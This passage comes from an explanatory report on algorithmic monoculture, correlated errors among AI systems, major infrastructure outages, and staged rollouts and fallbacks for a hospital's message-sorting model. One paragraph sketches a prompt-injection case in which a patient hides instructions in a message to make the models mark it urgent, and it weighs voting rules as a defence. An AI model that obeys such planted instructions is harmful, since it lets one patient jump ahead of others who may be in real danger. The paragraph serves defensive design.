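*Outcome homogenisation* is the extent to which particular people get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure it as:

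homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates

Independent failures give a value of 1. If three sorters each mislabel 5% of messages, and all three mislabel the same 3%, the value is 0.03 ÷ 0.05³ = 240.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared parts raise homogenisation by training simple models on credit and census records. Some sets of models learned from the same records, and others from separate records drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally raised homogenisation, but the error rates were almost identical, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

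Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. On photographs of celebrities, models built on the same pretrained model failed the same people less often than models trained from scratch. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they suspect that the models trained from scratch had all learned the quirks of one small collection of photographs.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three systems on each of eleven datasets, including these four:

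| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotion, RAFDB | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands, DIGIT | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of text, WAIMAI | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Spoken commands, FLUENT | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

In all four rows, the two less accurate systems shared between 53% and 59% of the most accurate system's errors. Homogenisation is about 4 in the first row and 260 in the last, but the measure can reach much higher values when errors are rare, so the difference doesn't mean that the three systems in the last row are far more alike.

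Improvements mostly helped people whom another system already served. Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 of its mistakes on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, all on cases that at least one of its two rivals got right. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues studied, cases that every rival also got wrong made up 27% of the mistakes a system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct.

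Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a comparison of three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. On darker skin, the models were all right or all wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. On lighter skin, this happened slightly less often than independent errors would produce. The dermatologists showed no such racial difference, but their outcomes were even more homogeneous overall than the models', so relying on people doesn't guarantee varied mistakes.

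These systems are several years old, and the tests used standard datasets, not real customers' records. The results are still good evidence that some people fare badly with every product on the market. Because the products came from different companies, the results also weaken the premise that using several vendors would solve the problem.

### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Raghavan later defended monoculture against most of its critics. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) considers objections about exclusion, agency and information, mainly in hiring.

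They reject the exclusion objection. If 90 firms each hire a different person from a pool of 100, ten people remain jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm, although sharing changes which ten. Even with a shared algorithm, a candidate whom one firm passes over may be the next firm's first choice, because the first firm has already hired the favourite.

Whether sharing one algorithm makes it more likely that a whole group is shut out depends on assumptions about the algorithms' biases. A critic might argue that it does, because one algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 algorithms are to be biased against it at once. Hedden and Raghavan answer that candidates can miss out under different algorithms without ranking near the bottom of any. A candidate whom all 90 firms rank second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan also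 say that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm decides.

Another version of the objection is that a shared algorithm might make each candidate either certain to get a job or certain not to, whereas different algorithms might give most people some chance. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* argues that people with a claim to some good have a serious complaint if winning it was "never on the cards" for them, and defends lotteries weighted by the strength of each claim. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires such lotteries when some candidates are better qualified. Even if it does, certain outcomes can be closer to the right chances than a more even split. If two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%, giving them 100% and 0% is closer than giving each 50%.

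They also don't accept that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless every year, since a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. Different algorithms can also leave the same person out repeatedly. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, each firm hires its first choice and B gets no job. B still gets none if both rankings reverse the next year.

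Much of this reply depends on there being a fixed number of places, and many background models make decisions that have no such limit. If every bank uses the same fraud check and it wrongly blocks a customer's payments, that doesn't free up a place for anyone else. If the banks used different checks, one of the customer's other cards might work. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can exclude more people where opportunities aren't exclusive, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Their reply is therefore strong for hiring but weak for fraud checks and speech recognition.

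They think there are arguments on both sides about agency. Monoculture could make it harder for people to improve their prospects after a rejection, but only if the algorithm ignores what they can change. Using different algorithms also rewards people who can afford to send many applications. A single algorithm gives everyone the same target to game, but if firms use different algorithms, an applicant can still pick one and game it. Having firms share an average of many algorithms would make gaming any one of them less useful.

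The information objections still partly hold. Several independent judgements contain more information than one, so firms with different algorithms can hire better people overall. Hedden and Raghavan reply that real algorithms make correlated mistakes, that firms can look for new information when it is worthwhile, and that a shared algorithm can combine the separate judgements. In their simulation of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms did best when they all used the average of their estimates, slightly worse when each used its own estimate, and worse still when they all used the same single estimate.

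Hedden and Raghavan find a related objection about exploration the most compelling. A system that always picks what looks best may never discover that it has underrated something. For example, a fraud check yields no evidence about the honest payments it blocks. They prove that, in a simple model of such choices, separate systems are more likely than a shared one to identify the better of two options in the long run. But many platforms experiment deliberately, and hiring forces some exploration because firms can't all employ the same person. In their hiring simulations, a shared algorithm that pooled the separate systems' initial information did about as well as those systems or better. They concede that pooling may be impractical, since someone would have to collect all the separate judgements.

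### Independence from people and from training data

People could supply some of the diversity that models lack, as long as they don't adopt the models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found highly correlated errors among three models, also looked for those errors in human forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. It used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

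Human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20. But they also moved towards what eventually happened, and after controlling for this, the models had no detectable influence (p = 0.36). The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from just before the launch with forecasts from about two months after it, using predictions from models that didn't yet exist. It therefore provides little evidence about whether people copy models now.

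Even before ChatGPT was released, the forecasters' biases across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. This suggests that models learned some human biases from their training data, although five areas are too few to be sure. If they did, a nurse who checks the message sorter may miss some of the same emergencies it does, even without seeing its labels.

Developers could also try to build models that fail on different cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask in *Monoculture Robust Learning* whether one dataset can produce several accurate models that are rarely all wrong about the same case. The answer depends on why the models fail.

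Retraining on the same data doesn't help if the data lack examples the model needs. Suppose one patient message in 1,000 describes a rare emergency, and nothing else in the data shows how to recognise it. A random training set of 1,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no example, and every model trained on that set may then miss the emergency. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 messages and to 0.09% with 7,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data can reduce this kind of joint failure.

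If the failure comes from randomness in training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples, retraining on the same data can help. Let q be the chance that one training run gets a particular case wrong. Let ρ be the most that two runs with the same random choices but different data can disagree about it. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most:

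(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 10% and ρ at 0.25, the limit for three models is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. But training methods this stable need a great deal of data, so it is usually cheaper to train each model on separate data. Even two weaker models, each trained on half the data, can have a lower joint error than one model trained on all of it and used twice.

These guarantees cover yes-or-no decisions, and the result about halves assumes that one of the rules the model could learn is perfect. Many commercial products use models that share a pretrained base, a case Cohen and colleagues leave to future work. Joint error matters most where one correct answer is enough, as when a borrower needs only one bank to approve a loan. A message sorter benefits from lower joint error only if the hospital group acts on a warning from any one model.

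### Fairness and continuity need different kinds of diversity

Arguments about monoculture often combine two aims. One is fairness to people who face decisions from many organisations, which requires those organisations to make different mistakes. The other is keeping a service running, which requires a backup that still works when the main model fails.

| Arrangement | Varies who suffers from mistakes | Keeps the service running |
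|---|---|---|
| One model on two separate clouds | No | Yes, if the clouds don't fail together |
| Two models from one provider | Partly | Not if the provider fails |
| A different provider for each hospital | Partly | No, but an outage may affect only some hospitals |
| One combined model that all hospitals share | No, though there may be fewer mistakes | No |

A standby model that judges messages as the main one does can be an advantage for continuity, because patients then get the same treatment during an outage. But a standby does nothing for fairness if it gives the same answers as the main model, or if nobody uses it until something breaks. A single hospital group can arrange its own continuity, but whether a patient its sorter misjudges will fare better elsewhere depends on what other organisations choose. A combined algorithm like the one Hedden and Raghavan simulated might improve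 accuracy where it is practical to build, but if it stopped working, it would stop for every organisation that relied on it.

### What extra models cost

A second-choice model usually makes more mistakes than the first choice. Suppose the hospital group's best model mislabels 5% of messages and its second choice 8%. If the group splits its 10,000 daily messages evenly between them, the number of wrong labels rises from 500 to 650. If it uses the second model only when the first is down, say 1% of the time, the average is 503 a day. Without the second model, an average of about 100 messages a day would arrive unlabeled.

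Having several models vote on every message can reduce mistakes, but not if the extra models are too weak. Suppose the best of three models errs on 5% of messages, all three share half of those errors, roughly as in the commercial systems, and they otherwise fail independently. If the other two models each err on 8% of messages, the vote errs on 3.1%. If they each err on 20%, the vote errs on 6.4%, which is worse than using the best model alone. The vote stops helping when their error rate reaches about 16%.

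Each model also needs its own prompt, connection and tests. If three models each change four times a year and the hospital group edits its instructions six times, it has to run 30 retests a year, compared with 10 for a single model. The group can reuse its labeled messages, but someone must still investigate the failures.

Splitting messages among models also makes monitoring harder. When one model handles every message, grading 100 random messages a day reveals a rise in its error rate from 5% to 7% after about 11 days. If three models each handle a third of the messages, each gets about 33 graded messages a day, and detecting the same rise in one of them takes about 33 days. The fault affects a third as many messages for three times as long, so it still causes about 2,200 extra wrong labels. Three models are also likely to have more faults in total than one. Splitting the traffic prevents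 one fault from affecting everyone at once, but it doesn't reduce the total harm from silent faults unless the group also grades more messages.

Each added provider is also a security risk, because it could leak any patients' messages it receives, and its connection uses a password or key that someone could steal. Several models may still be harder to manipulate than one, depending on how the hospital group combines their answers. Suppose a patient adds hidden instructions to jump the queue, and each of three models has an independent 10% chance of following them. The attack would succeed about 3% of the time if at least two models had to agree to move the patient up, but about 27% of the time if one were enough.

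| Rule for marking a message "urgent" | Chance that the attack works |
|---|---|
| Any one model says so | 27.1% |
| At least two say so | 2.8% |
| All three say so | 0.1% |

The rule that misses the fewest real emergencies is also the easiest to abuse, and it causes more false alarms. Two sorters that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless messages would together flag up to 10%, and nurses would have to read them.

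### When one well-tested model is safer

One model is usually safer when the alternatives are much less accurate, or when the team can properly test and monitor only one. It also suits work in which identical cases must get identical treatment, and services that can safely pause or be handled by people during an outage. For example, a nurse at a small clinic that gets 50 messages a day could read them all when the model that sorts them stops working. A second model would bring the clinic little benefit and give it another supplier to check and another prompt to maintain.

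The hospital group has more reason to pay for a second model, because its nurses can't suddenly sort 10,000 messages by urgency. It would still do better to keep that model as a tested standby than to send it half the messages, unless the two prove about equally accurate. If the group is mainly worried about missed emergencies, it should first test both models on messages from the group's own patients, and count how many of the main model's misses the second model catches and how many false alarms it adds. If the second model catches few of them, the money would be better spent on nurses to check more of the main model's labels.

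## How faults spread: what past infrastructure outages show

A standby model helps the hospital group only if the fault that stops the main model doesn't also stop the standby. How far a fault spreads depends on the systems around it. Operators and governments have closely investigated large outages in electricity, cloud computing and aviation, so these outages are useful for studying how a small fault becomes a large failure.

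| Outage | Fault | Trigger | First sign | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American blackout, August 2003 | Alarm software that could stall; overgrown trees | Power lines sagged into the trees | Phone calls from other companies | Up to 4 days in the US, longer in Ontario |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A program that read a value it didn't have | A new data file | Computers crashed | 10 days for about 99% of computers |
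| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Two programs could change one record at once | One of them ran slowly | Database errors | About 14 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | No safe handling of an oversized file | A change to database permissions | Website errors and an automated test | About 3 hours for most traffic, 6 in full |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | A dormant Windows defect | Heavy load on fewer servers | Servers stopped responding | About 24 hours |
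| Federal Aviation Administration, November 2026 | A network design flaw, still in dispute | Installation of a new device | Unstable links at 17 control centres | Almost 5 hours |

### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. In its final report of April 2004, a task force of the two governments traced the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. At 2:14 pm the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled without any warning that it had stopped. The server running it failed at 2:41. A backup server automatically took over its programs, including the stalled one, and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server soon after 3 pm without asking the operators whether their alarms worked.

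Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. on August 14, 2003, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. They were carrying only 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated loads, but FirstEnergy had let the trees grow too tall. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Staff at other companies phoned about the lines, but FirstEnergy's operators doubted the reports because their own screens showed nothing wrong. At about 3:42 they realised something was wrong with their computers. At 4:06 a protective device on another large line registered the heavy load as a short circuit and disconnected the line. The cascade then crossed much of the northeastern US and Ontario in about seven minutes.

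The stalled alarm left the operators less time to respond, though it didn't cause the lines to touch trees. They had an hour between the first tree contact and the cascade, and for more than half of it they didn't know that their alarms had failed, because an alarm system that has stopped looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

### CrowdStrike in 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. In July 2024, a data file listing patterns of activity for Falcon to detect crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, explains that one type of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to match against them. For months this did no harm, because every earlier file allowed any value in the last field, so the program never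 tried to read the missing one. The July 19 file required a specific value in that field. The program read past the end of its list and crashed the computer, and many computers crashed again at every restart.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent the data files to everyone at once, because they were meant to counter new attacks quickly. It withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but this did not fix most of the computers that had already crashed. Technicians often had to start them one at a time in a recovery mode and delete the file.

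The computers crashed from a common cause rather than a cascade. Each received the same fault through the channel CrowdStrike had built to deliver security updates, and the crashed computers didn't affect one another.

### Amazon and Cloudflare in 2025

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, began in the software that updates the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. AWS runs several copies of this software so that updates continue if one fails. According to AWS's summary of the event, one copy ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new address record with an old one. Another copy, which had just applied the new record, was clearing out old ones and deleted the record now in use. This left DynamoDB's address empty, and an engineer had to fix it because the software couldn't. The fault could not have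 occurred if AWS had run only one copy.

Engineers restored DynamoDB's address in under three hours, but the outage lasted about 14. The system that rents out virtual machines uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical servers, and it had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB returned, that system tried to restore contact with all of them at once, and the attempts timed out. Engineers had to hold back new work and restart parts of the system. Later that morning, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because network settings were slow to reach new machines.

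Cloudflare's outage a month later involved a background model. Cloudflare carries traffic for many of the world's websites, and the model scores each request on how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring software reads a file that lists the features the model uses. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network. On November 18, 2025, engineers changed database permissions, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate rows. The file grew past a limit of 200 features, and the program that read it crashed.

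The permission change reached the database gradually, so some rebuilds produced a good file and others a bad one. Websites failed, recovered and failed again, which made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time and added to the confusion.

An older version of the traffic software did not crash, but it gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked likely bots turned away real visitors. One bad file therefore caused an obvious failure in the new version and a silent failure in the old one. In both cases the fault was in the database query that prepared the model's list of features, not in the model itself. An evaluation of the model alone would not have tested that query.

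### Microsoft and the FAA in 2026

Several large organisations had outages within a week in November 2026, starting with Microsoft, whose email service, Exchange Online, failed on November 12. In its final incident report, Microsoft (2026) blames a dormant Windows defect in the gateway servers that handle the service's traffic. Three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Servers stopped responding, and the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining servers.

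Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that gateway capacity fell by 14% and that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers went down. If 14 of 100 servers are lost, each remaining server carries about 16% more load than usual. If half of the remaining servers then freeze, the rest carry 2.3 times the usual load, which may be too much for a server that could handle the first increase. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC on November 12 until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultant's summary of the final report.

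On the afternoon of November 13, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States after communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft between airports. The FAA said that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had overwhelmed old equipment (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Its early findings pointed to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites, and flights resumed at 8:15 pm, almost five hours after the trouble began. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the ground stop.

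The companies still disagree about the fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says a recent move from copper wire to fibre made it worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new device, says it worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it. On December 1, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, testified to both a bad installation and a "design flaw" that nobody noticed until three elements combined (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). The next day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed L3Harris before the Senate. His department has asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris and accepts that the FAA's oversight should have been better (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026).

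L3Harris had already installed 68 similar devices without trouble, but that record is limited evidence of safety. If each installation carried the same independent risk, 68 successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 4.3%, or about one installation in 23. A rare combination of conditions also might not have occurred in any of those 68 installations.

### Did AI-driven patching cause the cluster?

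One explanation for the outages of November 2026 is that AI models are finding security holes faster than companies can safely close them. Attackers can work out what a published fix repairs, so companies have to install it quickly, and a hurried fix can break something else. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) collects what the organisations said about their outages.

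| Organisation | Its own explanation | Specific evidence of AI-driven patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A dormant defect in a network fix from the summer; not "AI / agents" | None |
| FAA | A flood of network traffic | None; L3Harris was modernising old equipment |
| JPMorgan | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems | Statements about banks in general |
| Apple | An internal update | None |
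| National Security Agency (NSA) | A failure during scheduled maintenance | A direct statement by a senior official |

The evidence that patching contributed to an outage is strongest for the NSA. In October, AI had helped to find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the resulting patches, and that this had happened at the NSA. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the other outages and Clayton's broader account that companies generally were patching on a "much larger scale". That account doesn't fit the FAA, whose contractor was replacing routers that were about 20 years old.

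For the banks, the evidence is more indirect. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked botched patches to the "banking outages". The *Washington Sun* reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same, but it relied on three anonymous sources. *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (Crosscheck, 2026) found that the official explanations, including JPMorgan's, contradicted the story. Then, on November 24, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, publicly attributed recent banking glitches to real-time security patching prompted by AI, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). Moynihan doesn't run JPMorgan, but his statement makes the patching explanation more credible for banks. That explanation is also compatible with JPMorgan's,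 since a patch can contain a software bug.

Microsoft denied that AI or agents caused the failure, but it didn't specify what its summer fix was for. An AI-discovered vulnerability could have prompted the fix, though nobody has produced evidence that one did.

Some of the clustering may also be chance. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) cites figures from Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services. The site received nearly six million US reports in the seven days to November 16, the most in any week for a year. Yet the previous 30 days had only three major outages, fewer than the typical five. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and that cascading failures had been happening for decades.

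Even so, more patching should cause more outages if nothing else changes. Suppose each patch has an independent 0.2% chance of causing an outage. A bank that installs 50 patches a month then has a 9.5% chance of at least one outage that month. With 500 patches, the chance is 63%, even though each patch is no riskier than before. Haste also makes each patch riskier. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 employees patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. Cliff Steinhauer, a security specialist quoted by Forlini, says that staff don't always have time to test every update fully. He expects the problem to ease as companies repair the underlying flaws. That depends on AI finding old flaws faster than programmers and their AI tools write new ones.

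Urgent fixes have caused outages before. On December 5, 2025, less than three weeks after its bot-detection failure, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in the web software React. As part of that work, engineers switched off an internal testing tool through a settings system that sent changes to the whole network within seconds. The change exposed an old bug and, for 25 minutes, disrupted about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

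### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with two properties will have serious accidents however well people run them. The first is *complex interaction*, which means that parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily understand. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that each step follows quickly from the last with little slack, so nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because one department can have a bad year without disrupting the others. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how its parts interact. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow also warned that adding safety devices creates new interactions. The surplus copies of AWS's updating program are an example.

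Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with very few accidents. They looked at US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian electricity company. In these *high-reliability organisations*, people report small faults readily, rehearse for surprises and keep spare capacity. In an emergency, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank.

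Perrow's theory explains several of the outages well. Microsoft's outage required a dormant defect and three conditions that were harmless on other days. At Cloudflare, a permission change intended to improve database security disabled websites through its effect on a bot detector. The theory fits the CrowdStrike outage less well, because the fault was an ordinary mismatch between 20 values and 21, which a simple test could have caught. That outage was severe only because of tight coupling, since the file reached so many computers before anyone could react. Perrow had classed power grids as having fairly simple interactions. The 2003 blackout suggests that control software had since made those interactions more complex, or that he had underestimated their complexity.

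The Berkeley researchers' account fits the 2003 blackout better. The technicians never asked the operators about the alarms, the operators dismissed warnings from outside, and the company hadn't cut its trees. People in the organisations that La Porte and colleagues admired would probably have done at least one of those things differently. The FAA's response in 2026 also fits the Berkeley account, because the agency gave up service to protect safety. But electricity and air traffic control were two of the Berkeley group's examples of high reliability, so working in a careful industry evidently doesn't guarantee reliability.

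Critics have faulted both theories. Scott Sagan examined the safety record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found so many near misses that he largely sided with Perrow. Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow's two properties were too vague to measure and that few accidents qualified as normal ones. Nancy Leveson and colleagues later argued that the Berkeley group's organisations weren't especially complex or tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, so their success didn't refute him. An aircraft carrier's crew, for example, can delay flights in bad conditions.

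Outage reports can't settle the dispute, because they cover only the changes that went wrong. L3Harris and the FAA had completed about 3,700 conversions from copper to fibre by December 2026, and few people had reason to study them. Hindsight also makes almost any failure look like an unforeseeable coincidence or like carelessness, depending on which details the investigator picks.

Slack is valuable under both theories. A company that runs a background model can rarely predict every interaction between its prompt, gateway, model and database, but it can control how quickly a change passes through them. Loosening the coupling is therefore more practical for the hospital group than removing the complexity.

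### Slowing a fault down

In a *staged rollout*, an operator releases a change to a small share of systems and widens the release only if those systems keep working. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of computers and waited an hour, it might have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, the company introduced staged releases for such files and gave customers more control over when they received them.

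CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had careful procedures for releasing programs, but their faults came from files they treated as data. An AI service has many such files. The hospital group's prompt is ordinary text, its gateway settings are a few lines long, and anyone with the right password may be able to change either in seconds. A change to either can do as much damage as new code, so both need the same release stages and tests.

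Automatic systems need limits because their attempts to repair a fault often spread it. AWS promised to add "velocity control", which restricts how much capacity its load balancers can remove when health checks fail. The hospital group could apply the same idea by letting its gateway move at most a tenth of the messages to another model in any ten minutes, unless a person approves more. That would slow the response to a genuine outage, so the limit should be looser when the main model has stopped altogether than when it only seems unhealthy.

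*Rollback* means returning to a previous version that worked. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes how Microsoft used it in an earlier outage of its Azure cloud. Engineers first blocked all further configuration changes to stop the fault from spreading, then restored the "last known good" configuration in phases to avoid overloading the servers as they came back. Rollback works only if the operator has kept the old version and can still reach the systems that need it. CrowdStrike had the old file but couldn't deliver it to computers that crashed before connecting.

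Alarms should depend on as little as possible of what they monitor. FirstEnergy's backup server took over the alarm program from the main server in its stalled state, so it didn't provide an independent check. It is better to have an alarm that sounds when an expected signal fails to arrive. If the message sorter's monitor sends a short "still working" message to a separate service every minute, that service can detect a stall and page an engineer after three minutes of silence. The hospital group should also set off the alarm deliberately from time to time to check that it still reaches the engineer, whose phone number may have changed.

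Slower releases are harder to justify when the change closes a security hole. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage, and three days of testing would reduce this to 0.5%. If attackers have a 0.1% chance per day of exploiting the hole, waiting removes 1.5 percentage points of outage risk and adds about 0.3 points of attack risk. Waiting is then worthwhile unless an attack would do more than five times as much damage as an outage. If AI tools raise the attackers' chance to 1% a day, waiting adds about 3 points of attack risk, and makes sense only if an attack would do less than half as much damage as an outage. An operator under that pressure can shorten the stages of a release instead of skipping them, since even an hour-long stage would have exposed CrowdStrike's fault, and can start with a few of the systems that attackers can reach directly.

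### How a model update differs

A staged rollout relies on faults showing up in the first systems updated. A crash shows up within minutes, but a model that has become less accurate keeps answering, so the fault is harder to notice. Suppose a new version of the sorter raises the error rate from 5% to 7%, and the hospital group tries it on 1% of messages, or 100 a day. If nurses graded all 100 messages from one day, they would expect to find seven mistakes instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One day without visible problems is therefore almost no evidence that the release is safe to widen.

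With the cumulative test described earlier, detecting the change takes about 1,100 graded messages, or 11 days at this stage. The new version would make about 22 extra mistakes in that time, compared with 2,200 if it were handling every message. A staged rollout therefore still limits the harm, as long as each stage lasts long enough to detect the fault the operator is worried about. Anthropic's staged releases didn't catch its August 2025 bugs.

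An operator can learn faster by running the new version in *shadow mode*, in which both versions label every message but the queue software uses only the old version's labels. A computer can pick out the messages on which the two disagree, and a nurse reads only those. The 785 messages in the earlier comparison with a pinned version would arrive in under two hours, and the nurse would judge only the 31 or so that just one version got right, plus any that both got wrong in different ways. The new version's labels don't affect any patients during the trial. However, the hospital group has to pay for two models during that time, and the method works less well for agents because their actions change what they encounter next.

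Programmers can also inspect an ordinary software change line by line and often work out which functions it could affect, but they can't do this with new model weights. Training that improves a model's answers about medicines might change how it reads slang, so the hospital group has to retest the whole task, not just the part the developer meant to improve.

A developer's careful staged rollout of a new model version may not protect a particular customer. Suppose 20 of the developer's customers use the model to sort patients' messages, and the developer first gives the new version to a random 1% of all its customers. There is an 82% chance that none of the 20 is in that first stage, so a fault that affects only their kind of work would probably go unseen. If the developer instead sends 1% of every customer's requests to the new version, each hospital group gets a few bad labels among thousands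 of good ones and may not notice them. Customers need to stage the rollout themselves, which they can do only if the developer lets them choose when to switch.

Rollback is also less certain. A company can usually keep an old copy of its own program, but a customer that rents a model loses the old version when the developer retires it. Even when a customer chooses a fixed version, the servers and software that run it can change, as Sonnet 4's users discovered in August 2025. If the hospital group rewrote its prompt to suit the new model, it has to restore the old prompt along with the old model. The wrong labels will still be in the database after that, so someone has to find the patients who are waiting because of them. If the group has trained another model on those labels, someone has to check that model as well.

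## Graceful degradation: what a service does when its model fails

Requests keep arriving while engineers repair a faulty model or roll it back. A service with *graceful degradation* loses function in planned steps and keeps its most important functions longest. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* uses Google Search as an example. Under heavy load, Search favours higher-ranked web pages, which can make the results less accurate. It recomputes the results when the load falls.

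Redundancy, by contrast, aims to maintain full service. If the hospital group runs its queue software on two identical servers and one breaks, the other does the same job. A *fail-safe* system stops in a harmless state, as a train does when its air brakes lose pressure. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault. Aircraft flight controls have to do this because a plane can't stop in mid-air.

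The right fallback depends on whether stopping is harmful. A model that checks code changes can usually stop and leave the changes waiting, unless one of them closes a security hole that attackers are using. If a model that drafts replies to patients stops, clinicians can write their own. A bank whose fraud model fails has no harmless way to stop, because blocking every payment leaves customers unable to pay and approving every payment lets fraud through. The bank could instead approve small payments under fixed rules and hold large ones for its staff to review.

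Stopping the message sorter is harmful too, because emergencies would sit unread among thousands of other messages. The queue software also needs a value for messages without a label. If it files them as "routine", an obvious outage becomes a silent failure, much as Cloudflare's older software gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Marking them "urgent" would make that label useless. A separate value, "unsorted", avoids both problems.

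### Fallback steps for the message sorter

The hospital group could plan three steps below its main model:

| Step | Trigger | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Second model | 20% of calls to the main model fail or time out over two minutes, or a manager switches it off | Some accuracy: 8% of labels are wrong instead of 5% |
| Keyword rules | The second model fails the same test | Most judgement: the rules find "chest pain" but miss "an elephant sitting on me" |
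| Queue for staff, in order of arrival | The rules stop working, or nurses find that they miss too many emergencies | All sorting, and nurses' time for other work |

The main Claude outage on September 3, 2026, lasted almost three hours, according to Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*. Suppose both of the hospital group's models fail for three hours on a busy morning, when 600 messages arrive an hour. Two nurses are free, and each can read 120 messages an hour. If they read in order of arrival, 1,080 messages are still waiting after three hours. An emergency message that arrives one hour into the outage has 360 messages ahead of it and waits an hour and a half to be read.

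Now suppose the keyword rules flag 15% of messages and catch 60% of the hazards (both invented figures). The nurses can read the 90 flagged messages an hour as they arrive. If 8% of messages describe hazards, 144 arrive during the outage, and the nurses see about 86 of them promptly. The other 58 wait longer than they would have without the rules, because the nurses read flagged messages first. An unflagged emergency that arrives one hour into the outage waits 2.4 hours instead of 1.5, unless a model comes back sooner. Once a model is back, it can label the backlog in minutes if the queue software has kept the messages.

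Automatic triggers suit failures that software can count. Evidence of a silent failure comes from samples that nurses grade and builds up over days, so a manager should decide whether to switch models. Switching back also needs a rule, such as 15 minutes of successful test calls, or the software may alternate repeatedly between models.

### Amazon's case against fallbacks

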